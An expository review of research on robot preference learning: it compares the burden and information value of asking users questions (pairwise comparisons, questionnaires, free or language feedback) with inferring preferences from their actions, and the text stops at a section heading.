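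Shankar and colleagues tested three ways of collecting preferences with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury and stroke. The participants' average score for physical independence was 48 out of 91. They watched recorded videos of a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The researchers asked about each person's preferences for how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

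Every participant tried all three methods, in an order that varied from person to person:

- **Questionnaire.** They picked levels for the settings in seven parts of the task. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- **Spoken or written feedback.** They watched the task in phases and commented freely, using anything from 4 to 226 words. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- **Pairwise comparisons.** They chose between two configurations of the robot at a time. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants had completed 41 on average.

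Thirty minutes for 41 comparisons is about 44 seconds each. At that pace, all 153 would take 1 hour 52 minutes, assuming nobody slows down.

Participants also rated the comparisons as more burdensome than free feedback on all six NASA-TLX scales. Free feedback and the questionnaire were much closer, with free feedback scoring lower on mental and physical demand but slightly higher on average effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher scores to one participant who was still exhausted from the comparisons. Without that person, free feedback scored better on effort and frustration too, so the order of the methods and the small sample of ten clearly affected this result.

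The participants' disabilities may not be the main reason for the 44 seconds. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), online workers rated videos of a robot reaching, pouring and spinning. Each worker took 22 to 23 minutes to give 30 ratings, or about 45 seconds per rating. People in both studies probably spent most of that time watching the robot. If so, shorter clips would reduce the burden more than a faster way of entering the answer, although a person with limited hand movement would still benefit from both.

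### The baseline asked every pair

The study is good evidence that asking about every pair is impractical. It didn't test the methods that most researchers on preference queries propose, which choose a small number of informative questions. Shankar and colleagues say even those methods demand too much interaction, but they didn't measure how much they demand.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, and 36 make 630. Shankar and colleagues used every pair because they didn't want to assume that preferences are transitive (if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C). Their example is a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. These preferences could be transitive, though. Speed and silence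 interact, and a reward function can represent this with one extra feature for "fast and silent". A robot could learn that feature's weight without asking about every pair.

The same pace of 44 seconds gives a rough idea of what other numbers of questions would cost:

| What the user does | Time |
|---|---|
| Fills in the questionnaire | 4 minutes (measured) |
| Gives spoken or written feedback | 6 minutes (measured) |
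| Answers 10 comparisons | 7 minutes |
| Answers 15, as for each method in the mini-golf study | 11 minutes |
| Answers 41 | 30 minutes (measured) |
| Answers 70 to 100, as in simulated driving and tossing | 51 to 73 minutes |
| Answers all 153 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Answers 5,000, as in some neural-reward experiments | 61 hours |

Ten well-chosen questions would take about as long as free feedback. Whether ten would be enough depends on how much the person's preferences vary across the task. Suppose there are three settings with three levels each. If the person wants the same levels throughout, there are 27 possibilities, and five perfect answers could in principle identify the right one. If the person might want different levels in each of the task's seven parts, there are about 10 billion possibilities, and the robot would need at least 34 perfect answers, which would take 25 minutes.

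The questionnaire covered all seven parts in about 4 minutes because people could state a level directly. But one person's "slow" may be another's "medium", and someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new task.

### Turning a remark into rules for a robot

Free feedback is quick for the user but difficult for the robot to use. A remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" doesn't specify whether the robot should slow down everywhere or only near the person. Shankar and colleagues use language models to turn such remarks into explicit rules, in three steps:

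1. **Interpret the remark.** Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a description of the user's abilities, the phases of the task, the available settings and a transcript of the feedback. For each phase, it sorts this information into categories from a clinical framework that occupational therapists use. It then writes down a default for each setting, any exceptions and the reasons. For example, the robot should normally keep a medium distance, but a large one when it approaches the user's side, because the user felt uncomfortable there.
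2. **Write the rules.** The same model converts these statements into one decision tree per setting. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a permitted level, such as "slow". Ordinary robot software can then apply the rules, so the language model never controls the motors.
3. **Check the structure.** The system repeats the first two steps ten times, because a language model can produce different rules each time. GPT-5.1 scores each set of trees on whether every question checks a single observable fact, whether the branches are distinct and whether every path ends in a permitted level. The system keeps the set with the highest score, and if none of the ten is perfect it asks a human to review them.

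Two experts traced all 42 interpreted preferences into the final trees and found no mistakes. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the users had said, and the users mostly agreed that the settings suited them.

These checks show that the rules matched people's remarks, but not that free feedback led to better behaviour than comparisons or the questionnaire would have. Shankar and colleagues didn't compare the resulting behaviours, partly because nobody finished the comparisons, and they haven't yet run the rules on a physical robot. They also tested only people who could speak or type. Someone who communicates through a slow or unreliable device might find it harder to give a spoken description than to choose between two options.

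### Comparisons against other kinds of feedback

Koppol and colleagues compared a single choice between two options with other single acts of teaching. They recruited 144 people online, and half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land upright between two flags. Each participant gave four types of feedback, with five questions of each type: steering the craft (Showing), giving a recorded landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (Categorizing), choosing the better of two landings (Sorting), and marking the best part of a landing with a slider (Evaluating).

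Choosing between two landings came out in the middle:

| Measure | Comparison against steering | Against a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Against marking the best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the pink circle | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rated mental effort | No clear difference | Higher | Lower |
| Time to respond | Longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Confidence in the answer | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
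| Frustration | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Overall preference | Less preferred | More preferred | More preferred |

The other half of the participants gave the same four types of feedback on captions for photographs. Comparisons again ranked second in overall preference, this time behind thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

Comparisons probably took longer because each one involves two videos, while a thumbs-up involves only one. It is more surprising that steering did so well, given the argument that demonstrations are hard to give. But participants steered with just four keys, so the result doesn't carry over to harder controls, such as those of an arm with many joints. Merker, Walker and Bobu have since compared queries with demonstrations in which people guide an arm by hand. Five questions are also too few to reveal fatigue. And most people would agree on which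 landing is better, so these judgements were less personal than a choice about laptop clearance.

The study also shows why one measure of mental effort isn't enough. In the caption task, participants rated marking the best part of a photograph as the hardest type of feedback, yet they reacted fastest to the pink circle while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on this task and so had more opportunities to respond to the circle. A researcher using only reaction times would have concluded that this type of feedback, which participants disliked most, was the easiest.

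### When people prefer a robot that asks

A robot that never asks can also be tiring to teach, because the person has to work out what it still needs to learn. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied this with a humanoid robot called Simon. Their 24 participants taught it simple concepts using coloured paper shapes. For instance, a "house" was a pink triangle on top of any square. The person arranged two shapes and told Simon whether they made a house. Simon could then ask for a change, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle.

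Each person taught the robot Simon in four modes. Simon never asked questions in the first, asked after every example in the second, asked only under certain conditions in the third, and asked only when the person invited questions in the fourth.

Participants preferred all three versions of the robot Simon that asked questions to the passive one. They found these versions more enjoyable and more intelligent. The questions also helped Simon learn. When it asked none, only 6 of the 24 participants taught it the concept exactly. One participant found constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think".

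Some participants also complained that the constant questions made them feel bombarded, and some felt they had become less important to the process. When participants had to choose between the two more restrained versions, two thirds preferred the one that waited to be invited to ask, and the rest preferred the one that decided when to ask. Inviting questions gave people more control, but they had to remember to do it.

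The robot Simon needed fewer labelled examples to learn a concept when it could ask questions, but the teaching sessions weren't significantly shorter. People tended to underestimate how much it had learned, and they kept teaching after it had learned the concept. Well-chosen questions may therefore save people time only if the robot also shows them when it has learned enough.

Participants could ignore Simon's questions, so Cakmak and colleagues also measured how often people answered. The researchers expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when the robot asked less often, but people answered the largest share when it asked after every example. One reason may be that people noticed that the versions that asked less often asked a larger share of useless questions, which Simon could already answer.

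All participants taught the passive version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The questions were also about facts about a category, not personal preferences, and answering one meant moving a piece of paper. Still, Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, in *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience*, found a similar benefit when people taught another system to connect language with the things it describes.

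A passive learner in these experiments is very different from a robot that observes its user in everyday life. People teaching the passive version of Simon had to invent every example themselves, whereas someone who carries their own mug around the laptop isn't teaching. The preference for a robot that asks is therefore evidence that questions can make deliberate teaching easier, but it is little evidence of whether people would rather answer questions than be observed.

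### Order, timing and repetition

Even easy questions can be tiring in an awkward order. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that a robot that always asks about whatever it is least certain of can make the teacher's job harder, leading to slower answers or more mistakes. For example, it might ask about mugs, then windows, then mugs again. They compared this standard strategy with one that avoided such jumps and with a hybrid of the two. In a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot, the hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. A single question's information gain doesn't include the effort of switching topics, because it ignores what the person was thinking about just before.

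Timing can affect the quality of people's answers even when it has no visible effect on their workload. In an experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people in virtual reality sorted crates while a robot carried crates to and from their workstation. They used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group answered a prompt after every third delivery, and the other gave feedback whenever they chose.

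The prompted group gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 in the other group. The researchers found no credible difference in NASA-TLX workload scores or in the time each answer took. Prompted answers were 93% positive, compared with 78% of volunteered ones, and they corresponded less closely to how safe people later said they had felt. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The prompted group made only four more button presses on average in a session of up to 15 minutes, so the result doesn't show that frequent prompts don't burden people.

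*Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) offers mixed evidence on whether people give less feedback as time goes on. Researchers often say they do, and the paper cites earlier work for this. Its 71 participants played six short games of Space Invaders with a robot and pressed keys to approve or disapprove of its play. The robot reminded them to give feedback once in the third game and once in the fourth. In the ten seconds after the reminder, participants pressed the keys at a rate of 19.8 times per minute in the third game and 14.2 in the fourth. Feedback over whole games did not differ significantly between any two of the six.

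Candon and colleagues suggest that reminders lose some of their effect when the robot repeats them. People may give less feedback because of fatigue, but they may also stop once they are satisfied. Participants in this study also knew that the robot wouldn't change its play during the session, so they had little immediate reason to continue. They found the robot less annoying when it spoke of "we" and the team than when it spoke of "I", but the wording didn't affect how much feedback they gave.

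### Why simulated answers say little about burden

Most evidence that one querying method is more efficient than another comes from simulated users. Cakmak and colleagues noted in 2010 that most reported gains from letting a learner choose its examples came from automated answers. Simulated users don't capture the time people take to answer, their boredom, their declining care over many questions, or the interruption to whatever else they are doing.

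A simulation can show how many answers a method needs if people behave as the model assumes, but not how long those answers take or how people feel about giving them. Suppose one method needs 20 questions that take 44 seconds each, and another needs 30 questions that take 20 seconds each because the clips are shorter. The first looks better in a simulation but takes the user nearly 15 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the second.

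Burden can also change how many questions a robot needs to ask. If people answer a balanced two-way question wrongly 5% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.71 bits of information. If tiredness or an awkward question order raises the error rate to 20%, the maximum falls to 0.28 bits, and the robot needs about two and a half times as many answers. The extra questions may tire the person further. Most simulations leave this out because they make errors depend only on the difference in reward between the two options.

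### Costly compared with what?

There is a strong case that queries are a burden when people face a long sequence of questions or find each answer physically or mentally demanding. The case is much weaker for a few questions put to someone who has already sat down to teach the robot. Comparing every pair would take about 27 times as long as the questionnaire in the study by Shankar and colleagues, while ten comparisons would take less than twice as long. Answering questions can even be a relief compared with having to think of every example.

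None of these studies compared a robot that asks questions with one that learns from what its user was going to do anyway, though that comparison matters most for choosing between asking and observing. Answering even one question takes more of the user's time at first than being observed does. But if the robot infers the wrong preference, the user later has to put up with its behaviour or correct it.

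The burden of a question also depends on what it interrupts, and some algorithms account for this when they decide whether to ask. The time spent answering adds up across tasks. Seven minutes of questions about carrying a mug may be reasonable once, but ten questions for each of 20 household jobs would take almost two and a half hours, and the robot would have to ask some of them again whenever the user's preferences changed.

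## Ways to ask fewer and easier questions

Researchers who favour asking reply that much of this burden comes from poor questions. They have tried four remedies: giving the robot a better initial idea of what it still needs to learn, getting more out of each answer, showing options that people can easily tell apart, and using answers from other people or language models. Each can save the user some work but also needs something extra, such as demonstrations, training data or more feedback later.

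### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

If a user has already demonstrated a task a few times, the robot can use what it learned as the starting point for its questions. But demonstrations can also make the robot confident about a preference the user doesn't have. If the user was too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to the laptop, the robot will infer, under the standard method, that the laptop doesn't matter.

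Suppose careless demonstrations leave the robot at 20 to 1 in favour of "be quick" when the user actually wants "keep clear". Each time the user chooses the detour over the direct route, the odds shift towards "keep clear" by a factor of 7.4. After one answer the robot still favours "be quick" by 2.7 to 1, and after two it favours "keep clear" by 2.7 to 1. A robot starting from even odds would favour "keep clear" by 7.4 to 1 after one answer.

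In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues remove the misleading part of the belief before the robot asks anything:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant, so a wide spread suggests neglect. To decide what counts as wide, the robot uses simulated demonstrations, some by people who care about the feature and some by people who don't.
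2. A language model reads a description of the task and picks out features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot classes each remaining feature as well taught or poorly taught.
3. The robot approximates its belief about the weights with a bell curve and edits it. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features. For the poorly taught ones, it erases what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible. It holds the weights of the irrelevant features close to zero, more tightly the likelier they are to be irrelevant.
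4. The robot chooses questions by information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, so it picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those.
5. Before the questions begin, the robot tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it. It then interprets each answer as if the other features had played no part.

Merker and colleagues tested the edited belief in two simulated scenes, one with the coffee cup and one in which an arm carries a utensil past a stove. Each simulated user gave ten demonstrations and neglected one or two of the four features that mattered. On average, results with the edited belief were 13.0% better than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the user had neglected both the distance to a person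 and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Much of the gain seems to come from discarding misleading evidence. A version that only held the irrelevant weights near zero beat the standard method but did worse than the full one. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discards good information and is worse off until the user's answers replace what was lost.

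### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues then tested the edited belief and the explanation with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks with both features, with each one alone, and with neither. Each feature significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. With an explanation, participants found the questions easier to answer and reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX. The edited belief had no effect on workload. Better questions could have saved effort only if the robot had been allowed to stop sooner, but everyone answered the same number of questions.

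The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features and told participants which four objectives to care about, including staying away from the laptop. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they were assigned more efficiently when they know where to look. Some users expressing their own preferences might take the robot's message as a hint that the laptop should matter, which this study couldn't have detected.

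Some participants disliked being steered. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another preferred to choose their own balance of features. Participants' rankings of the four versions showed no significant overall preference.

The simulations give some support to these participants' view. When one feature had been neglected and simulated users attended only to that feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The robot can't learn how to trade distance from the laptop against keeping the cup upright from answers that depend only on the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

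They also compared the workload of answering these questions with that of guiding a robot arm by hand. The scores for hand guidance came from 12 other people in their earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which the robot named the neglected feature and asked for new demonstrations.

| NASA-TLX score | Answering queries | Guiding the arm by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
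| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. Queries spare people the effort of moving the arm, but there is no clear evidence that they are mentally easier. The robot also needs an initial set of demonstrations to identify what the user neglected, and neither column includes the work of providing them.

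The earlier study also shows why naming the feature can help. When the robot only acted out what it had learned so far, participants often misidentified what it had got wrong. Even so, Merker and colleagues report that five of the 12 participants preferred watching the robot's attempt, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching often said it gave them a concrete way to fix the mistake.

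### Getting more out of each answer

One way to raise the one-bit limit on a comparison is to let the user say how much better the preferred option is. If the user can call either the detour or the direct route "slightly better" or "much better", there are four possible answers and a limit of two bits. The information gained will usually be less than that, partly because people use "slightly" and "much" differently.

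The robot can also ask the user to rank three trajectories. There are six possible rankings, which raises the limit to about 2.6 bits, but the user has to watch a third clip. Robots usually treat a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, in which the person picks a favourite from all three and then from the remaining two. Suppose the user ranks the wide detour first, the ordinary detour second and the direct route last. With β = 1, this shifts the odds towards "keep clear" by a factor of about 400. Choosing the wide detour over the direct route in a single comparison would shift them by a factor of about 55.

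Users can also give a reason. If the preferred route is both smoother and further from the laptop, the robot can't infer from the choice alone which difference mattered. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle, along with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a neural network to predict both the choice and the tags. Three annotators judged pairs of trajectories without knowing which method had produced them. When the human reward had a low weight in training, their preference rate was 33% for the vehicle trained on choices alone and 65% for the one also trained on reasons.

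However, the reason tags may not have caused the improvement. Nayak and colleagues also trained a network without tags but with a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, a standard way to stabilise learning. Its preference rate was 68%. With a higher weight on the human reward, the penalty alone reached 82%, compared with 67% for tags alone. Adding tags to the penalty didn't raise the preference rate at either weight. Tags might still help a robot learn one person's preferences, but this experiment gives little reason to make users supply them.

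### Saying what should change

With comparative language feedback, the robot shows one trajectory and the user says how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove", which gives both an answer and a reason. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) train one network to represent trajectories as lists of numbers and another to do the same for sentences. Training aligns the difference between two trajectories' representations with the representation of a sentence describing that difference. The robot can then add the representation of the user's remark to that of the trajectory it showed to get the representation of an imaginary, improved trajectory.

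Each remark provides two kinds of evidence. It shows that the user prefers the improved trajectory to the original, as an ordinary comparison would. The user also chose to mention the stove rather than speed or height, so moving away from the stove is probably the improvement they want most. In simulation, the robot learned better with both kinds of evidence than with either alone.

Hirota and colleagues tested this with ten people and a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and answered 20 comparisons in another. Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for language, and participants also rated the trajectories the robot learned from it more highly. Each remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison. The difference would probably have been much larger if participants hadn't had to type their remarks, since they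 watched one clip instead of two.

Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. Composing a remark may be quicker than watching a second clip but can still feel like more work than picking an option.

The comparisons were also a weak baseline, because the robot chose the pairs at random. Hirota and colleagues tested well-chosen questions for the language method in a separate study with ten people. Survey scores rose by about 8%, but the improvement in the ratings of the learned trajectories wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that with only 32 trajectories to choose from, 20 random picks overlapped heavily with 20 well-chosen ones.

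Much of the work moves to the designers. For the spoon task, they collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences and matched them using hand-written features such as speed and distance from the pan. The robot understands only remarks about objects in this data, and it can't yet use less direct ones, such as "Be careful around that stove."

### Options that look different and keep improving

Informative questions can still discourage the user. Choosing questions by information gain favours options that score equally well under the robot's current estimate, because the robot can't predict which one the user will choose. Once the estimate is nearly right, the user also finds these options about equally good, and when the score is a weighted sum, they tend to be mediocre. The user keeps seeing unimpressive options and can't see that the robot's estimate is improving.

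*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CMA-ES-IG, a method based on the optimisation method CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws options at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After the user ranks them, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the favourites and widens the distribution in directions that seem promising. The options improve from one round to the next, but many of them fall close to the centre and look alike. CMA-ES-IG instead draws many options, sorts them into a few clusters and shows the user the middle of each cluster. It relies on the distance between clusters to make the options informative and doesn't calculate information gain, despite the "IG" in its name.

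Dennler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. Alignment in the table measures how closely the estimated weights match the true ones, averaged over the session. A perfect match scores 1.

| Features per behaviour | Alignment with information gain | Alignment with CMA-ES-IG | Time to choose a question (information gain) | Time to choose a question (CMA-ES-IG) |
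|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.4 s | 0.004 s |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.8 s | 0.004 s |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 2.3 s | 0.004 s |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 6.3 s | 0.005 s |

Information gain learned the weights more accurately with few features, but CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG also chose questions about 500 times faster with 16 features and about 1,000 times faster with 32. The options it offered were better on average for every number of features tested.

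Fourteen people then used the three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them objects and to teach a small tabletop robot to make happy, sad and angry gestures. Afterwards they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst. CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, plain CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. Participants also thought CMA-ES-IG adapted to them more than the other two did. They found it easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain.

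These tasks had only four and six features, and in the simulation information gain had learned more accurately in that range. People may therefore prefer a method that learns slightly less from each answer if they can see it working. Visible progress might also save time, since the people who taught the robot Simon kept teaching after it had learned the concept. But Dennler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants stopped earlier, and they couldn't check the learned preferences against the true ones.

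The method also needs varied, competent behaviours to show. The researchers prepared 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures in advance, and acknowledge that such collections often take a lot of resources to make.

### Borrowing answers from similar users

If many people have already answered a robot's questions, a new user may not have to answer them all. Someone who wants the mug kept clear of the laptop may share other preferences with earlier users who wanted the same, so the robot can guess those preferences from the earlier users' answers.

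*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREC, a method that finds such groups and learns one reward model for each. Users label short pieces of robot behaviour as good or bad. PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels, retrains each model on its group's labels, and repeats. The retraining also gives a little weight to labels from outside the group, so that labelling mistakes distort a small group's model less.

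Fewer reward models also mean fewer robot behaviours to check for safety. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered medical exoskeletons, which the United States regulates as medical devices. A manufacturer would find it hard to validate a separate learned controller for every patient, but might be able to validate three or five.

In simulations of four walking and running robots, each of 30 users provided 50 or 100 labels. PREC with three or five groups of users generally served people better than one model for everyone or a separate model for each person, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Individual models did poorly because each was a neural network trained on very few labels. The result doesn't show that pooling would beat a personal weighted sum of a few known features, which needs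 much less data.

All 30 users were scripts, and they were more alike than real people. Each script scored behaviour on the same three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency, and never gave a lower score for more of any quality. The scripts differed only in how much each quality counted. None represented a user who cared about something the others ignored, or who wanted the opposite of what the others wanted. A real user like that would still be assigned to the nearest group and get a robot suited to other people.

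### Turning a conversation into rules

A language model can also work out what to ask. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that starts from a few example requests, such as fetching a drink to go with a sandwich. A language model looks for differences the user hasn't yet addressed between the possible responses, such as whether the drink is hot or cold, and asks about them. It then writes the answers as numbered rules, such as avoiding caffeinated drinks after lunch.

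The system later checks how often its decisions match what the user wanted. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the system may ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current rules on the decisions it has made since the last update, so that one confused answer doesn't overwrite rules that work.

Thirty people answered up to five questions, then tried CLIPR and two alternatives on written kitchen scenarios. On scenarios like those used to prepare the questions, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a system that kept the conversation without turning it into rules and 61% for one that learned from continual corrections. On less familiar scenarios, the three scored 87%, 85% and 81%, respectively. Participants also rated CLIPR as less frustrating and said it took less effort.

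The study used one fixed set of preferences throughout, so these figures measure how well each system recovered a given profile. That may be easier than working out what someone wants in their own kitchen. The method also assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision the robot carries out. In the experiments, stored labels provided these verdicts, but at home the user might have to answer five questions at the start and then give feedback after every drink.

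CLIPR's rules also cover choices between named options, such as which drink to fetch, but a rule like "keep the mug away from the laptop" doesn't specify how many centimetres of clearance are worth two extra seconds. The system for users with paralysis avoided this problem by limiting each setting to a few levels, such as "slow" and "medium".

### Why a model can't answer for a particular user

Having a model answer the questions instead of a person would reduce human effort the most. Vision-language models already do this for tasks such as button-pressing in *PRIMT*. It is usually clear which of two attempts at pressing a button went better, so when a model's answer differs from a human expert's, one of the answers is probably wrong.

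Personal preferences vary, so two people can watch the same pair of routes and correctly give opposite answers. A model that receives only the two clips has no information about which person it is answering for. Better vision or reasoning can reduce its mistakes about what happens in the clips, but can't supply that information.

Hyk and Saisubramanian's experiments give a rough idea of the size of the problem, although they used language models and written options. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose between actions that all satisfied a request, but only one action matched the user's preferences. Without information about the user, the models picked the preferred action 50% of the time in kitchen tasks, 28% in tidying tasks and 31% when fetching objects. With CLIPR's rules, the figures were 83%, 48% and 67%. The preference profiles were artificial, so models might guess real people's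 preferences correctly more often, especially common ones.

But even perfect knowledge of what most people want wouldn't tell a robot what each user wants. Suppose 70% of users prefer the detour to the direct route. A model that always picks the detour is wrong every time for the other 30%. If there are ten independent preferences, each shared by 70% of users, fewer than 3% of users agree with the majority on all ten.

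These errors don't cancel out as a user's occasional slips do. Suppose a user wants speed, but the model gives ten labels that favour clearance. If the robot treats those labels as the user's own answers, it becomes almost certain that the user wants clearance. The user would then have to give ten contrary answers to bring it back to even odds. It is safer to use the model's judgement once, as a starting belief. The robot would then begin at 70% for "keep clear", and a single choice of the direct route would lower that to about 24%.

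General judgement can hide an unusual preference even when the robot uses it only as a starting belief. *Robots That Know What to Ask* prompts the language model to keep only features that "a typical human" would consider necessary, and to drop a feature if its importance is unclear. Suppose a user dislikes having hot coffee carried near the fruit bowl. A typical person wouldn't mind, so the method in *Asking Smarter Questions* would probably keep the weight on distance from the bowl close to zero. The robot would then expect the user to choose at random between two routes that differ only in that distance, so it would calculate almost no information gain and never ask. It would learn the preference only if the user brought it up or if it noticed how the user carries their own coffee.

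## Inferring preferences from what people do in a task

When a user carries their own coffee the long way round the fruit bowl, the robot gets evidence of a preference it would never have asked about. Researchers who favour observation start from cases like this. People in the middle of a task have little attention to spare for teaching, but they keep making choices, and each choice is evidence of what they want.

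### The case for observing

In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon recalls that people who played Space Invaders with a robot gave it little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Repeated reminders to give feedback would annoy them and might make them play worse. A robot can learn from people's actions without reminding them or adding to their work. For example, if it hands someone an object and they put it to one side, it was probably the wrong object for that moment.

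Everyday behaviour also produces a lot of evidence. Someone who carries a mug to their desk three times a day does so more than a thousand times a year, far more often than they would agree to answer a question about it. They are handling a real mug around a real laptop, so a bad choice has consequences, unlike a choice between two video clips. People also act on preferences they would never mention. For example, a user who asks for a mug is unlikely to add that the robot shouldn't knock over a vase on the way.

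However, a robot that learns from everything its user does has to observe the user constantly. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) describes long-term recording of where residents put their belongings as invasive and hard to scale.

### How PIE interprets an action

The pizza study introduced a method called PIE, short for Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback. The robot fetches ingredients and the person assembles the pizza, so the robot can't simply copy what it sees. Candon and colleagues connect the two roles by giving them the same preference weights:

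preference reward = w · φ_R(state, robot's action) + w · φ_H(state, person's action)

Here w is the list of weights, and φ_R and φ_H measure the same eight features for the robot's actions and the person's. Six features concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many ingredients can be on the shared workspace at once. If the person puts the cheese on first, the weight for that order rises, and a robot using the new weights will tend to pass the cheese first next time.

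At each step of the collaboration, PIE works as follows:

1. The robot notes the current state, takes an action and observes what the person does.
2. It records the person's action as accepted and every other action open to them as rejected. If cheese, sauce and olives are all within reach and the person adds cheese, the robot records "add cheese" as accepted and the other two as rejected.
3. If the person presses a button, the robot makes a second record, this time about its own action. "Acceptable" puts the robot's action in the accepted set and its alternatives in the rejected set, and "unacceptable" does the reverse.
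4. It calculates how probable each record is under a given set of weights, and multiplies the results for all the records so far:

   P(record | w) = sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted actions ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the actions in the record

5. It adjusts the weights to make the records more probable. The robot keeps many samples of the weights, improves each one from its previous value, and uses their average as its estimate.

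Step 4 uses the person's reward when the record is about the person's action, and the robot's reward when the record is about a button press. Both rewards include the goal reward, so the robot doesn't mistake a necessary step, such as adding mushrooms to a mushroom pizza, for a preference.

When the robot observes an action, in step 5 it compares the action's features with the average it expected under its current weights, and raises the weight of any feature that was above that average.

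PIE assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward and don't plan ahead. Candon and colleagues consider this reasonable when each action is a sizeable step, such as adding an ingredient, and most actions make progress. They acknowledge that the method would need to change for tasks where the reward comes only at the end.

### How many actions equal one answer

Suppose the robot watches its user carry their own mug across the desk. The user can take the direct route, which stays 10 cm from the laptop and takes 6 seconds, or a slightly wider one, which stays 20 cm away and takes 7 seconds. The wider route earns 1 more unit of reward than the direct one under "keep clear" and 1 less under "be quick".

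The user takes the wider path. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is e ÷ (e + 1), or about 0.73, under "keep clear", and about 0.27 under "be quick". The odds shift towards "keep clear" by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the user does the same on the next trip, the two factors multiply to about 7.4, the same shift the robot got from one answer to "detour or direct route?"

Users' actions aren't always consistent, though. Either kind of user takes the path they like less 27% of the time, so two trips agree only about 61% of the time and otherwise cancel out. One trip provides 0.16 bits of information on average, compared with 0.47 for the question, and it takes about four trips to match the question. A user may make that many coffee trips in little more than a day.

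The robot needs more trips to match one answer if it trusts actions less than answers. At β = 0.25, each trip shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so it takes eight consistent trips to match one answer given at β = 1. The calculation also treats every trip as an independent choice, which is doubtful for someone who always walks the same way out of habit.

A robot that learns by observing also has to wait for a situation in which different preferences would lead to different behavior. If the quickest path is the one that stays farthest from the laptop, the robot could watch a hundred trips without learning whether the user cares about speed or about avoiding the laptop.

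### PIE with simulated and real cooks

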